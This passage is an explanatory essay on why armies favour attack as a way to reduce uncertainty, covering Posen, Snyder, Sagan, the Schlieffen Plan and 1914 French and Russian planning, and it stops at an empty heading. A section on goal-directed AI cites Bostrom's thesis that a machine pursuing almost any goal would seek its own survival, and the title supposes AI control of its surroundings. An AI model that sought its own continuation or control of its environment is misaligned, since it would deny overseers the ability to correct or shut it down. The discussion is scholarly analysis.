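# Uncertainty reduction as a motive for offensive military doctrine and for AI control of the environment

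## What do doctrine, initiative and uncertainty mean here?

A commander who attacks across a border with three roads chooses the road and the time, and the defender has to react without knowing either in advance. In 1984 two American political scientists, Barry Posen and Jack Snyder, each argued that this difference in uncertainty partly explains why armed forces tend to favour attack. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) similarly argue that a system pursuing almost any goal would do better in surroundings it can predict, and so would have a reason to make them predictable.

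Both arguments depend on uncertainty reduction, which means acting to make events more predictable, either by learning about the world or by changing it. Putting scouts on the three roads does the first, and invading does the second. An invasion settles where the first battle will be fought, but the invader still can't be sure its columns will get there on time.

### Doctrine and initiative

Military doctrine is the shared, institutionalized principles by which an armed force prepares to fight. Armed forces have doctrine for everything from an infantry company on patrol to the use of nuclear weapons. The argument about offensive doctrine concerns the top level, where the general staff decides what sort of war the whole force will train and buy equipment for. A force with an offensive doctrine plans to win by attacking and disarming the enemy, while one with a defensive doctrine plans to win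 by stopping the enemy's attack.

Doctrine is about means, so it does not reveal a state's goals. A country that wants no new territory may still plan to respond to any threat by invading the neighbour that makes it. Having an offensive doctrine also does not mean that a state has decided to start a war. Political leaders normally make that decision. If they strike first, they are acting on a guess about the rival. The attack is preventive if they expect the rival to be stronger relative to them in the years ahead, and preemptive if they think the rival is about to attack.

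Initiative is the ability to choose when, where and how the fighting happens, so that the other side has to react. Attacking usually gives a commander the initiative, at least on the first day. But a defender who blocks two of three roads and trains every gun on the third has also chosen where the battle will be. An attacker whose tanks have run out of fuel has lost the initiative while still on the offensive. Showing that commanders want the initiative is therefore not enough to show that they want to attack.

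### Three things a commander may not know

Uncertainty, in the plainest sense, is not knowing what will happen, but scholars have used the word loosely. Sund, Galavan and Huff (2022), in *Uncertainty in Strategy Research*, complain that business strategy scholars often treat risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and volatility as the same thing. They themselves tie uncertainty to cases where nobody can put a probability on future events. A table of definitions in Lipshitz and Strauss's *Coping with Uncertainty* supports the complaint. It lists one 1981 work as using "uncertainty" to mean both having no idea which state of affairs holds and knowing only the odds, and as using "risk" to mean the same two things.

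In war, it is useful to distinguish uncertainties by their subject. Commanders may be uncertain about the enemy's moves, such as which road the enemy will take, in which week and with how many divisions. They may also be unsure how well their own organization will perform, since units get lost, radios fail and reserves arrive late. And they may be unsure who will win and with what losses.

Different kinds of uncertainty can move in opposite directions. A defender on the border knows little about the enemy's moves but a good deal about how its own troops will perform, because they hold prepared positions close to their depots and have rehearsed on that ground. An invader chooses the time and place of the opening battle, which reduces its uncertainty about the enemy's first moves. But it becomes less certain of how its own army will perform, because the army has to cross unfamiliar country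 and bridges that the enemy may blow up, with supply lines that lengthen every day.

It is harder to say whether attacking first makes the result less uncertain. If the enemy was certain to attack, a surprise attack may make victory more likely and the outcome easier to foresee. If the enemy might never have attacked, the invader has given up a probable peace and started a war that either side could win.

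The management scholar Frances Milliken offered another division, separating state uncertainty (what the environment will look like), effect uncertainty (what that will mean for one's own organization) and response uncertainty (what to do about it). In *A Conversation on Uncertainty in Managerial and Organizational Cognition*, Milliken recalls that the measures then in use had lumped these together. The scheme suits a manager reading market trends, but it has no separate category for the fear that one's own people will fail to carry out the plan, which is a large fear in war. The sociologist James Thompson's list of sources of uncertainty, which Lipshitz and Strauss also cite, is a closer match. Its three sources are the environment, the dependence of an organization's parts on each other, and a poor grasp of cause and effect, which roughly correspond to the enemy, one's own side and the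 result.

### Why organization theorists care about uncertainty

The idea that organizations dislike uncertainty came from research on firms and public agencies in the 1950s and 1960s, not from the study of war. It began with a claim about the limits of the human mind.

James March and Herbert Simon set out that claim for organizations in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Its core is bounded rationality, the idea that people have too little information, time and computing power to compare every option and pick the best. Instead they satisfice, meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough. Large organizations cope by dividing a problem into parts and giving each part to people who follow set programs. Later scholars have cited the book far more often than they have tested it, so its standing rests more on how well it makes sense of what people see in offices than on confirmed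 predictions.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described two ways of satisficing. A planner can simplify the model of the world until the best answer is computable, or use a more realistic model and accept a good enough answer. Simon thought the classical theory of perfect rationality might work tolerably well for stable markets, but failed worst under uncertainty and where rivals try to outguess each other. War has both features to an extreme degree.

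Augier's *Behavioral theory of the firm* (2013) treats Richard Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) as part of the same research effort as *Organizations*. Cyert and March proposed that firms mostly avoid uncertainty instead of including it in their calculations. A firm reacts to this month's complaint and puts off the ten-year forecast. Where it can, it also arranges a negotiated environment, in which long contracts, customary price mark-ups and agreed budgets save managers from having to guess what others will do. This arrangement makes each party predictable to the others, whereas an invasion is meant to leave the other side more confused.

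There is evidence of that harsher approach in business too. *Strategic management of uncertainty*, a paper on profit-seeking firms, describes managers whose decisions sometimes aggressively create uncertainty in the environment. But in the energy industry, according to *The Management of Risk and Uncertainty*, decision makers who are unsure how to respond tend to delay, hedge and protect their existing assets, and often let another company go first. If dislike of uncertainty can produce price agreements, disruption and delay, it cannot by itself explain a preference for attack, which must also depend on something about armies or war.

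Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) gives the most detailed account of what organizations do about uncertainty. A passage from its opening chapter, reproduced in Nickols's *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (2019), describes the organization as open to outside influence but needing certainty to act rationally, and calls coping with uncertainty its central problem. Every organization has a technical core that does the actual work, such as the assembly line in a factory or the treatment of patients in a hospital. The core runs best undisturbed, so managers try to seal it off.

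Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, rewrote this argument in formal logic and had a computer program check the proofs. Their chain of steps is short:

1. An organization judges its technical core by how rationally it performs.
2. An organization tries to reduce uncertainty for any part that it judges in this way.
3. Influences from the environment cause uncertainty in the core.
4. So the organization tries to shield the core from those influences.

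Kamps and Pólos added two premises, that organizations have some control over the influences on their parts and that they attack the causes of a problem when they control those causes, and derived four methods. Buffering absorbs fluctuations inside the organization, as when a factory stocks spare parts in case a delivery is late. Anticipating and adapting means forecasting a constraint and rearranging resources to meet it. Smoothing reduces fluctuations outside the organization, for instance by charging less in the slack season. Negotiating, which is not on Thompson's own list, means trying to loosen constraints in the environment itself. Kamps and Pólos give the example of American employers who collectively shaped what compliance with equal-opportunity law would mean in practice.

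Two features of this reconstruction matter for armies. First, Step 2, which Kamps and Pólos call the engine of the whole theory, assumes rather than proves that organizations want certainty. Second, smoothing and negotiating apply only to those parts of the environment over which the organization has some control. Thompson did count armies among his complex organizations, and he put combat teams, with hospitals, in the class of work most open to outside disturbance. But unlike a factory's suppliers and customers, an army's enemy is trying to destroy it. A theory of shielding does not settle the military question of whether an army protects its core better with a fortified line or with a first strike.

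Much of the work inside the core follows standard operating procedures, which are rehearsed routines that an organization runs when a familiar situation arises. When an air-raid warning comes, for example, each member of an anti-aircraft gun crew performs a drilled task without discussion, and the gun is firing within seconds. Routines let thousands of people of ordinary ability act together and know what their neighbours are doing, which reduces uncertainty about the organization's own performance. They also make the organization rigid, because staff tend to run the closest routine they have even when it does not fit the situation, and they change routines slowly.

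The political scientist Graham Allison made routines central to one of his explanations of government conduct in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and his work brought the idea to students of foreign policy. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of his models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Armies clearly have routines, but we need evidence from each case to judge how far those routines dictate the choice between attack and defence.

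### Machines with a mission

A goal-directed AI is a system that chooses the actions it predicts will best achieve an objective. A simple example is a chess program that searches for the move most likely to win. The comparison with armies is useful because such a system need not have institutional motives, such as protecting a budget or advancing a career.

Expected utility is the standard way to write down what such a system maximizes. For each action, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

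EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Suppose that on the three-road border an invasion has a 60 per cent chance of a victory worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of a defeat worth −200. Its expected utility is 60 − 80 = −20. Waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of an enemy attack worth −100, and otherwise nothing happens, so its expected utility is −10. Waiting is better here, but other numbers could favour invasion. Simon granted that this kind of calculation had clarified a great deal, but held that in most cases neither people nor computers had the computing power to use it. Bounded rationality can therefore apply to machines as well as people.

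Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. In machine learning, the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model gave it, so unlikely events have high surprise. Entropy is the average surprise over everything that might happen. A defender who thinks the three roads equally likely faces log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of entropy about the enemy's route, while the attacker, who chose the road, faces none. But the result of invading is harder to predict than the result of waiting. With the odds above, invading has an entropy of about 0.97 bits and waiting about 0.47. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an invasion that is sure to fail has an entropy of zero. And calculating entropy requires probabilities, which a commander lacks under uncertainty as Sund and colleagues define it.

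Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) offers self-preservation as an example. A machine built only to count the grains of sand on a beach would have a reason to stay in existence, because otherwise the counting would stop. The claim that a predictable environment is also such a means needs a separate argument.

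### Mission or self-interest?

Organizational interest is what an organization wants for itself, such as budget, size, prestige and autonomy, as distinct from its assigned task. Mission optimization is choosing whatever best achieves that task, with no other aim. An air force follows its interest if it asks for bombers because they bring in money, but it optimizes its mission if it asks for them because it has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that bombing will win the war.

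The two can look identical from outside, and Thompson's theory explains why. Nickols lists several of Thompson's propositions, including that organizations seek power over those they depend on, and that they extend their boundaries to take in activities that would otherwise be critical sources of trouble. Thompson argued that organizations do this "under norms of rationality", that is, for the sake of the work. A general who demands more troops and less interference from ministers may want a bigger army, or may only want the plan to succeed.

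Armies have often preferred to attack, but this does not show which motive is at work. The test is whether a commander or machine with an assigned task and an adversary, but nothing to gain in money, rank or independence, could prefer to attack because of the mission alone.

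## Why did Posen and Snyder expect armies that want certainty to attack?

Posen and Snyder both started from the routines that an army rehearses in peacetime. Commanders design these routines for a particular kind of war, which Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, called the standard scenario. The routines work badly in a war that doesn't resemble the scenario, and an enemy who attacks first will probably start such a war. Posen concluded that an army has a reason to attack first, because it is then more likely to fight the kind of war it trained for.

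Snyder came to a similar view in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, an article from the same year as Posen's book. He asked why the general staffs of 1914 planned to attack when trenches, accurate firepower and railways all helped the defender. Part of his answer was that attack plans appeal to the staff officers who write them because such plans leave the least to improvise.

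The uncertainty in this argument is mostly about the army's own performance. Commanders want to be sure their troops will be able to do what they practised. The enemy's moves matter because they can make the practice useless.

### A river crossing

Two hypothetical armies, Blue and Red, face each other across a river. Blue has spent two years rehearsing a night crossing at one bend. Its engineers can put up a bridge in six hours, its tank crews know their order of crossing, and its gunners have a timetable of targets on the far bank. Red has rehearsed an advance over the road bridge at the coast, thirty kilometres away.

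If Blue crosses first, its engineers, tank crews and gunners do what they have practised. Red's troops, who trained to advance along the coast, have to find their way inland in the dark and hold a riverbank where they have never dug a trench. If Red moves first, Blue's bridging lorries are in the wrong place and its gunners' timetable lists targets that no longer matter. Blue's soldiers are as skilled as before, but their officers have to make a new plan under fire.

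So by crossing first, Blue carries out its own plan and stops Red from carrying out Red's. Blue could still get part of this benefit if it let Red attack first on the coast and then crossed at the bend. But that crossing would be harder than the one Blue rehearsed, because Red's tanks would already be on Blue's side of the river.

Blue could instead rehearse a defence of the coast bridge and be trained for a Red attack there, but Red may cross somewhere else. A defender needs a routine for each likely attack and a quick way to tell which one is under way, while an attacker can get by with one plan. This difference is the best support for Snyder's claim about improvisation. The argument is weaker where mountains or sea leave an attacker only one or two routes. It also applies mainly to the opening of a war, because once Blue's tanks are across, they have to deal with whatever Red's commanders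 do next.

Posen gave a historical example of the same limit. Before 1914 the German army added railway capacity on its own side of the Belgian border, but it could not do so on the Belgian side and had no reliable way to stop retreating troops from blowing up the lines.

The case for crossing also depends on how likely Red is to attack. Suppose Blue would win 70 per cent of wars that began with its own plan and 40 per cent of wars that began with Red's. If war is certain, crossing first cuts Blue's risk of defeat from 60 per cent to 30. If there is only a one in five chance that Red will ever attack, waiting carries a 12 per cent risk of defeat (0.2 × 0.6), and crossing still carries 30. On these figures, Blue reduces its risk of defeat by crossing only if it thinks Red is more likely than not to attack. That threshold would be higher if Blue also counted its losses in a war it wins. The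 advantage of running its own plan therefore gives an army a reason to want to attack if war comes, but a reason to start a war only if it believes war is probably coming anyway.

### Why armies and not firms?

The firms that Cyert and March studied dealt with uncertainty through contracts and customary prices. In a later, broader version of his argument, Posen gave several reasons why uncertainty is harder for armies to deal with. Armies are the only kind of formal organization whose declared purpose is to destroy one another. An army's rival will not sign a long contract to behave predictably, and it works hard to supply false information.

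Armies also get very little realistic practice. They spend most of their time at peace and may not fight a war for decades. A corps can have as many as 90,000 people, and few countries have the money or the empty land to exercise one at full size. Realistic training kills people, which a democracy at peace will tolerate only up to a point. No exercise can include an enemy who is clever, determined and trying to kill everyone taking part. Officers therefore go into a war without knowing whether their routines work.

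Posen added that modern forces are fragile because each part depends on the others. In the Gulf War of 1991, the main Iraqi headquarters hid from American intelligence by using its radios very sparingly, but the army it was supposed to direct largely collapsed. Forces can also lose their most valuable equipment in hours. Japan lost four aircraft carriers in a day at Midway in 1942, and Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a day in 1967.

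Posen drew two conclusions, and only one favours attack. The other is that soldiers need an agreed way of fighting to hold them together when peace turns into war. Doctrine gives them what he called a "fictive certainty" about war, which is uncertain by nature. A familiar defensive doctrine could do that as well as an offensive one.

Posen also concluded that, because the enemy has the same fears and the same fragile organization, each side wants to carry out its own doctrine and prevent the other from doing so. This leads to attack, under a golden rule that Posen described as doing to others what they would do to you, but doing it first. He said this is why officers value surprise, find a first strike tempting and keep their plans secret.

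Some of his own examples, however, show armed forces reducing uncertainty in other ways. After 1967 most air forces built stronger shelters at their bases, which made a repeat of the Israeli strike less likely without requiring an attack. Much of what can go wrong also comes from an army's own side, and attacking the enemy first does not prevent it. In July 1944, for example, American bombs fell short in Normandy, killing 112 American soldiers, including a general, and wounding 490. The American services have responded to their dependence on each other by acquiring capabilities of their own, so the navy has an air force and the army has thousands of helicopters. Thompson had predicted that organizations would extend their boundaries in this way.

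The wish for certainty therefore gives armies a reason to attack mainly when they expect to fight an enemy whose first move could wreck their plans. It is much less useful for predicting how they will handle accidents, supply or cooperation between services.

### Budgets, prestige and independence

Posen and Snyder both thought that attack had attractions besides certainty. Posen listed two that come from organizational interest. Offensive doctrines usually require more equipment and more complex equipment, so they help an armed force grow and get a larger budget. They also help it keep its independence, because a short campaign on foreign soil, planned in advance, gives civilians fewer chances to intervene.

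Snyder also thought that attack appealed to officers because it left diplomats and politicians the smallest role and brought the military prestige. Generals who promise a short, cheap, victorious war offer the public something worth paying for, unlike generals who promise a long stalemate in trenches, and they can make that promise without wanting a war.

The remaining motive Snyder described was professional. Officers train for war and come to expect it, and if war is coming anyway, it may be sensible to strike before the enemy grows stronger. In the river example, such an officer would put the chance of Red's attack close to one. The officer could make that estimate sincerely, with nothing to gain from it, and still be badly wrong. The expectation of war is separate from both self-interest and the wish for certainty, but an officer who wants certainty needs something like it to have a reason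 to strike first.

Some of the appeal of attack also seems to lie in soldiers' idea of what soldiering is, judging by an episode in Posen's restatement. In the late 1970s General William DePuy rewrote American army doctrine for a tank war in central Europe. The new doctrine concentrated on using tanks and anti-tank missiles to destroy as many enemy vehicles as possible, and included little on manoeuvre or counter-offensives. Posen thought it a reasonable response to what people then knew about armoured warfare. Many officers still resisted it, including some who wanted reform, and Posen attributed part of the resistance to a sense that the doctrine didn't feel right. Officers who cared only about predictability should have found much to like in it.

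All these motives usually push in the same direction, which makes it hard to measure any one of them.

### When do officers get their way?

Posen and Snyder expected armies' preference for attack to decide policy only under certain conditions, most importantly weak civilian oversight. Snyder argued that armies everywhere have this preference, but that it did most harm where relations between soldiers and civilian leaders had broken down, as he thought they had in different ways in Germany, France and Russia before 1914. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, his book on these three countries, he argued that such biases encourage offensive postures even when a state only wants to defend itself.

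Snyder also thought that the preference for attacking spreads more easily in tense times, when politicians who fear war pay more attention to officers. General staffs read much the same books and imitate the armies they respect, so one country's offensive doctrine can encourage another's. Snyder held that the desire to plan everything became dominant in the German general staff only under Alfred von Schlieffen, who took over in 1891. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870, did not believe that anyone could plan a whole campaign in advance.

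Posen compared his organizational argument with balance of power theory, in which states adjust their forces to the threats around them. In that theory, when a threat becomes serious, civilian leaders examine their generals' plans and change them if they do not suit the country's position. Organizational preferences therefore have the most influence when nobody outside the army is paying attention. Posen found balance of power theory more useful in his cases, so he was not claiming that the wish for certainty usually prevails.

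Ministers may reject a plan that really is the best way to beat the enemy's army, because they must also weigh allies, money and the lives of voters' children. Officers with good military reasons may therefore fail to persuade them, so the role of civilian oversight does not prove that officers act out of self-interest. Soldiers and civilians can disagree because they see their tasks differently, and their disagreement may also depend on the subject. Kimminau (2001), in *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy*, compared American strategy texts from 1995 to 2000 and found that the officers' texts were more offensive than the civilians' on how to fight, but less so on whether to fight.

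### An army with nothing to gain

Most of the argument about routines would apply even to an army with no organizational interest, only a task to carry out. Its soldiers would still have limited time and information and would need rehearsed routines to act together, and its enemy would still try to upset those routines. The army would therefore have good reason to fight on its own plan and to stop the enemy from doing the same.

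It is less clear whether a staff that cared only about the task would want to attack. It would if it thought war likely, if defending called for much more improvisation than attacking, and if its plan had a fair chance of lasting beyond the first few days. These judgements depend on the particular enemy and terrain, so the staff ought to change its mind when the facts changed. It could also have cited a respected authority in favour of defending, since Clausewitz considered defence the stronger form of war, as Biddle (1989) explains in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*.

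In *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive*, Carter (1998), an American air force officer, proposes a way to tell a reasonable preference for attack from an unreasonable one. He accepts that armed forces usually prefer attack for understandable and militarily sound reasons. He uses the term "cult of the offensive" only when a force keeps relying on immediate attack although it knows that defences have greatly improved or that political limits rule the attack out. To show that a cult existed, a historian must establish that evidence against the doctrine was available at the time, that the force had the chance to consider it, and that it rejected reform anyway. British radar surprised the German air force in 1940, but Carter does not treat this as evidence of a cult, because German planners had too little information to judge how much radar had helped the defence.

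Carter's standard is helpful, but it cannot identify self-interest. A force may cling to attack because attack brings in money, or because it has drilled the same routines for twenty years and changes them slowly. Even an unselfish army devoted to its task could make the same mistake, because the routines that make it reliable also make it slow to learn.

### Preventive war and nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, extended the argument to nuclear weapons in a 1994 article, which he later revised as a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Kenneth Waltz had argued that any government with the bomb will behave cautiously because nuclear war is so obviously catastrophic. Sagan replied that governments act through military organizations, whose habits and interests may lead them to take actions that a cautious government would not choose.

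One of those things is preventive war. Sagan gave five reasons why officers should look on it more favourably than civilians do:

- By selection and training, they tend to think war inevitable in the long run, so that fighting now looks better than fighting later.
- They understand victory as the defeat of the enemy's forces, and give less weight to diplomatic, moral and domestic costs.
- They favour offensive doctrines and decisive operations, which let them use their standard plans under conditions they control.
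- They plan one step at a time, and so concentrate on the war and neglect its aftermath.
- They regard the post-war world as the politicians' job.

The item about standard plans is Posen and Snyder's mechanism. None of the five items requires an officer to gain anything. They describe people conscientiously doing a narrowly defined job, so preventive war is better evidence for the power of the mission alone than most of what Posen and Snyder wrote about budgets and prestige.

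Sagan's main evidence came from the United States, which he considered a hard test because its civilian control is strong. Officers and civilians sometimes agreed. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, President Truman's senior military and civilian advisers recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. But officers and civilians clearly differed on preventive war against the Soviet Union. Truman rejected the idea publicly in 1950, and that September he fired the head of the Air War College for recommending it to the press. Several of the most senior air force generals continued to support it in private. An Air War College study of 1953 and 1954 proposed taking control of Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from eastern Europe.

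These officers gave reasons that involved uncertainty, but of a different kind from Posen's. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining of the air force warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on the whims of its enemies. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. Twining worried about what the enemy might do, and Radford about who would win. Neither warning was about whether American crews could carry out their drills. The record supports Sagan's claim that officers leaned towards preventive war, but only indirectly supports the idea that they did so to protect their routines.

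A few civilians, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, recommended the same policy. They had no stake in the air force's budget, so the reasoning can evidently persuade people with no organizational interest in it.

President Eisenhower, who had been a general, had no moral objection to preventive war. But he doubted that war was inevitable, and he came to think that the political damage from even a successful attack would be too great. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954, then described a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, starving and without a government. He considered the years after the war part of the task, and that was enough to turn him against attacking.

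Sagan argued that officers might win the argument for such a war in a country with weaker civilian control. He did not claim that the United States had come close to launching one. His chief example was Pakistan. In 1962 senior officers failed to persuade President Ayub Khan, who led a military-controlled government, to attack India while its army was fighting China. In 1965 Ayub's government went to war, hoping to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces.

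Sagan also looked at whether nuclear forces could survive an enemy's first strike, as they must to deter one. Here he relied much more on organizational interest. Officers would rather spend money on missiles and aircraft than on concrete shelters and missile trains. In the early 1950s, leading American admirals were reluctant to sponsor missile-carrying submarines because they feared for the navy's traditional programmes, and many submariners thought submarines were for sinking ships.

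But offensive planning also plays a part, because officers who expect to strike first, or to launch on warning of an attack, may see little point in spending money to survive one. In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, planned to send its bombers to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union in a crisis. The routine dated from the Second World War, when the air force's long-range bomber bases had not faced air attack. Air force rules also placed the facilities at each base close together to save money on pipelines and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the force on the ground. The command's officers resisted, partly for fear of wider interference in their operations, and the plans changed only after the analysts bypassed them and appealed to the leaders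 of the air force.

An army that cared only about its task would have less excuse for neglecting to protect its own forces, since its first strike might come too late. This neglect also gives commanders one more reason to strike first, because their bombers could not survive an enemy attack.

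## Did the wish for certainty shape real military doctrines?

An offensive plan alone is poor evidence that the planners wanted certainty. Better evidence would show their reasoning, for example that they praised attack because they could rehearse it, or kept to a rehearsed attack after their own exercises showed that it could fail. The uncertainty is mostly about an army's own performance and the enemy's opening moves, although American officers late in the Cold War also had to cope with policy changes in Washington.

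### Schlieffen's timetable

Germany before 1914 is the best case for the theory. From the early 1890s it faced an alliance of France and Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen's plan for fighting both, as historians long understood it, was to put seven-eighths of the army on the right of the western front and send it through Belgium into northern France within three or four weeks. It would then encircle Paris and the French army, and take trains east before Russia finished its slow mobilization.

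Snyder's evidence that this was more than sober calculation comes from the German general staff's own war games and plans. *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* recounts that Schlieffen's war games showed the French could defeat the invasion by moving troops across its path by rail, which is roughly what they did in September 1914. Early drafts of the plan discussed its weaknesses, including poor supply, too few troops and the danger of making new enemies by invading Belgium. Later drafts left out these problems, though nobody had solved them. Games played around 1900 had also suggested that a small German force could hold off a French attack. In 1912 the staff tested the alternative of attacking Russia and defending against France, but this failed after the staff weakened the German defenders and added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers.

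The elder Moltke, who doubted that a whole campaign could be planned, had served the same army and faced the same two neighbours, but by the 1890s he thought that defenders had the advantage. He favoured dividing the army between the two fronts and standing mainly on the defensive. Schlieffen's staff would not consider this approach, but Germany adopted it in 1915. Snyder also credits Moltke with teaching the staff to think in terms of short preventive wars, so he was no pacifist. The comparison suggests that a general who wants to avoid nasty surprises will choose to attack only if he also believes that he can control how the campaign unfolds.

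Some officers did cite the difficulty of improvising as a reason to attack. General Friedrich von Bernhardi, a popular military writer, claimed that larger armies favored the attacker because a defender needed so long to move huge masses of men. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collected many such statements from across Europe and considered this one forced. But it resembles Snyder's claim that a defender has more to improvise.

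Schlieffen also had reasons for favoring an offensive that had nothing to do with scripts. In articles written after he retired, he argued that no country could afford a long war of attrition with an army of millions. The historian Robert Foley, writing in Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross's collection *The Schlieffen Plan* (2014), notes that by 1905 defeat by Japan and a revolution at home had crippled the Russian army. France voted 193 million francs to modernize its fortresses and looked very unlikely to attack. Foley argues that if Schlieffen wanted to beat the French army while Russia was weak, he had to invade France, and that he had to go through the Low Countries to avoid the fortresses.

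Foley believes that Schlieffen did want this and recommended a first strike during that year's crisis over Morocco. Part of the evidence is weak. Annika Mombauer, another contributor to the volume, cites a 1926 letter in which Schlieffen's son-in-law wrote that Schlieffen had told a meeting twenty years earlier that this was the most convenient time for war with France. If Schlieffen did say it, his motive was a favourable balance of forces that would not last. That is a reason for preventive war that a general could hold without disliking improvisation.

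By 1914 the staff had committed itself to one plan. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II, who briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, wanted to send the whole army east. The younger Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor and the elder Moltke's nephew, refused, saying that the staff could not improvise the deployment of millions of men. The staff had kept an eastern deployment plan until 1913, so routine alone probably does not explain why it had no alternative. According to Ehlert and colleagues' volume, Georg von Waldersee, one of Moltke's senior officers, later said that the staff dropped the eastern plan partly to keep politicians from interfering at the last minute and spoiling the chance of war in the west. The uncertainty he wanted to remove came from his own government. His motive could equally have been devotion to the mission or a desire for independence.

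### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

Terence Zuber, a historian and former American army major, has argued since 1999 that Schlieffen's memorandum of 1905–06 was never a war plan. In his summary of the dispute, *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, he points out that the memorandum requires 96 divisions, but Germany had 72 in 1906 and sent only 68 to the western front in 1914. It also describes a war against France alone. Zuber concludes that Schlieffen wrote it to argue for universal conscription by showing what Germany could do with a much larger army.

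Zuber thinks Schlieffen really meant to let the enemy move first. In a staff exercise of 1905, three officers playing the French each attacked in a different place, and Schlieffen defeated each of them with a counterattack near the German railways. His last war game covered 42 days on two fronts. The Russians attacked on day 27 with 33 divisions. Schlieffen had 16 divisions in East Prussia, sent another 22 by train, and counterattacked on day 30. Three days later he began moving troops west, where the French and British had been advancing since day 23. By day 42 his forces had surrounded the main French army in the Ardennes.

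If Zuber is right, Schlieffen was practising improvisation, although Snyder used him as his chief example of a planner who feared it. A counterattacker has to wait to see which way the enemy goes and then move hundreds of thousands of men within days. Schlieffen would have been reducing a different uncertainty, about how his own army would perform, by fighting close to his depots and using railways he controlled.

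Most specialists reject Zuber's conclusion. One of his main sources is an unfinished manuscript by Wilhelm Dieckmann, an interwar archive researcher. Foley notes that it lacks the section on 1904 and 1905, the years in dispute. Dieckmann also had limited records because the general staff routinely burned old deployment orders. As for the missing divisions, Germany had used hastily formed replacement troops in 1866 and 1870, and in the First World War it raised four new army corps within six weeks. Gerhard Gross, one of the editors of *The Schlieffen Plan*, uses surviving staff records to argue that the plan existed. The deployment instructions for 1913–14 directed Germany's preparations primarily against France and provided for an advance across Dutch territory if the Belgian fortress of Liège had not fallen by the twelfth day.

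That instruction about Liège shows the staff preparing for something to go wrong. Terence Holmes, who has also argued against Zuber, similarly reads Schlieffen's memorandum as a sophisticated document that allowed for several French responses. If Holmes is right, the plan existed but is weaker evidence for Snyder, because a plan with several branches is not a rigid script. The German case therefore supports a weaker claim than Snyder's. The staff preferred attack, did not let its own evidence change that preference, and ended up with little freedom to change course. It is doubtful that it did so mainly because an attack leaves less to improvise.

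### Why France and Russia attacked

The French army planned little of its 1914 offensive in advance. Joffre, who commanded the army that year, later described Plan XVII, its war plan, as a plan for assembling the army. In a passage that Van Evera quotes, he said his only preconceived idea was to attack with everything he had. The attack had failed badly, so Joffre had reason to deny that there had been much of a plan. But other French statements also praise will and spirit far more than preparation. One officer, Georges Gilbert, came closer to Posen's argument when he wrote that the offensive "concentrates the thoughts of the commander on a single objective".

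Snyder himself explained the French case mostly by domestic politics. Republican governments distrusted the officer corps and wanted shorter service for conscripts. Both sides agreed that short-service conscripts could defend a position but only a disciplined, professional army could attack. Officers who wanted to keep long service therefore had a reason to insist on attack. The Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence, destroyed what trust remained. A new war minister, Louis André, promoted officers for their politics, cut service to two years and gave reservists a larger role.

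In 1911 the French commander-in-chief, Victor-Constant Michel, proposed to put reservists in a defensive line along the Belgian border. Joffre and his allies used the offensive ideas of a group of younger officers to discredit the proposal, and Michel lost his post to Joffre. In 1913 France returned to three-year military service. Michel had guessed correctly where the Germans would come, and an army anxious to avoid surprise might have listened to him, but by then the dispute was about what sort of army France should have.

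French officers also made honest mistakes about firepower. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed that better guns must help the attacker. He imagined 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders, each firing one round a minute, which gives the attackers an advantage of 1,000 rounds. If everyone fires ten times as fast, the advantage grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation ignores cover. If one shot in 100 hits a man advancing in the open and one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench, the attackers lose ten men a minute and the defenders two. Firing ten times as fast raises those losses to 100 and 20. A general who believed Foch's arithmetic would have attacked simply to accomplish his mission, even if he had no interest in certainty or budgets.

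Russia planned a defensive war as late as 1910. By 1912 it had committed to two simultaneous offensives, against Germany and Austria-Hungary, without enough troops for both. Snyder traced this to an unresolved dispute. Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany. He had a low opinion of the Russian army and feared that Russia could not survive if Germany defeated France first. Mikhail Alekseev, whose responsibilities lay on the Austrian front, was confident that his troops could beat the Austrians. Both men had powerful supporters, and no civilian had the authority to choose between them, so Russia divided its troops between the two offensives.

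The regional commanders, who would have to lead the troops, showed a trace of the wish for certainty. Most backed Alekseev because his offensive crossed flat country. They disliked Danilov's defensive plan of 1910 because it gave them no clear objectives, and his later plan to invade East Prussia because it required difficult manoeuvres on difficult ground against a strong defence. Their wish for a task they could carry out led them to dislike one offensive as well as the defensive plan, and it does not explain the decision to attack on two fronts with too few men.

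### Allies who needed rescuing

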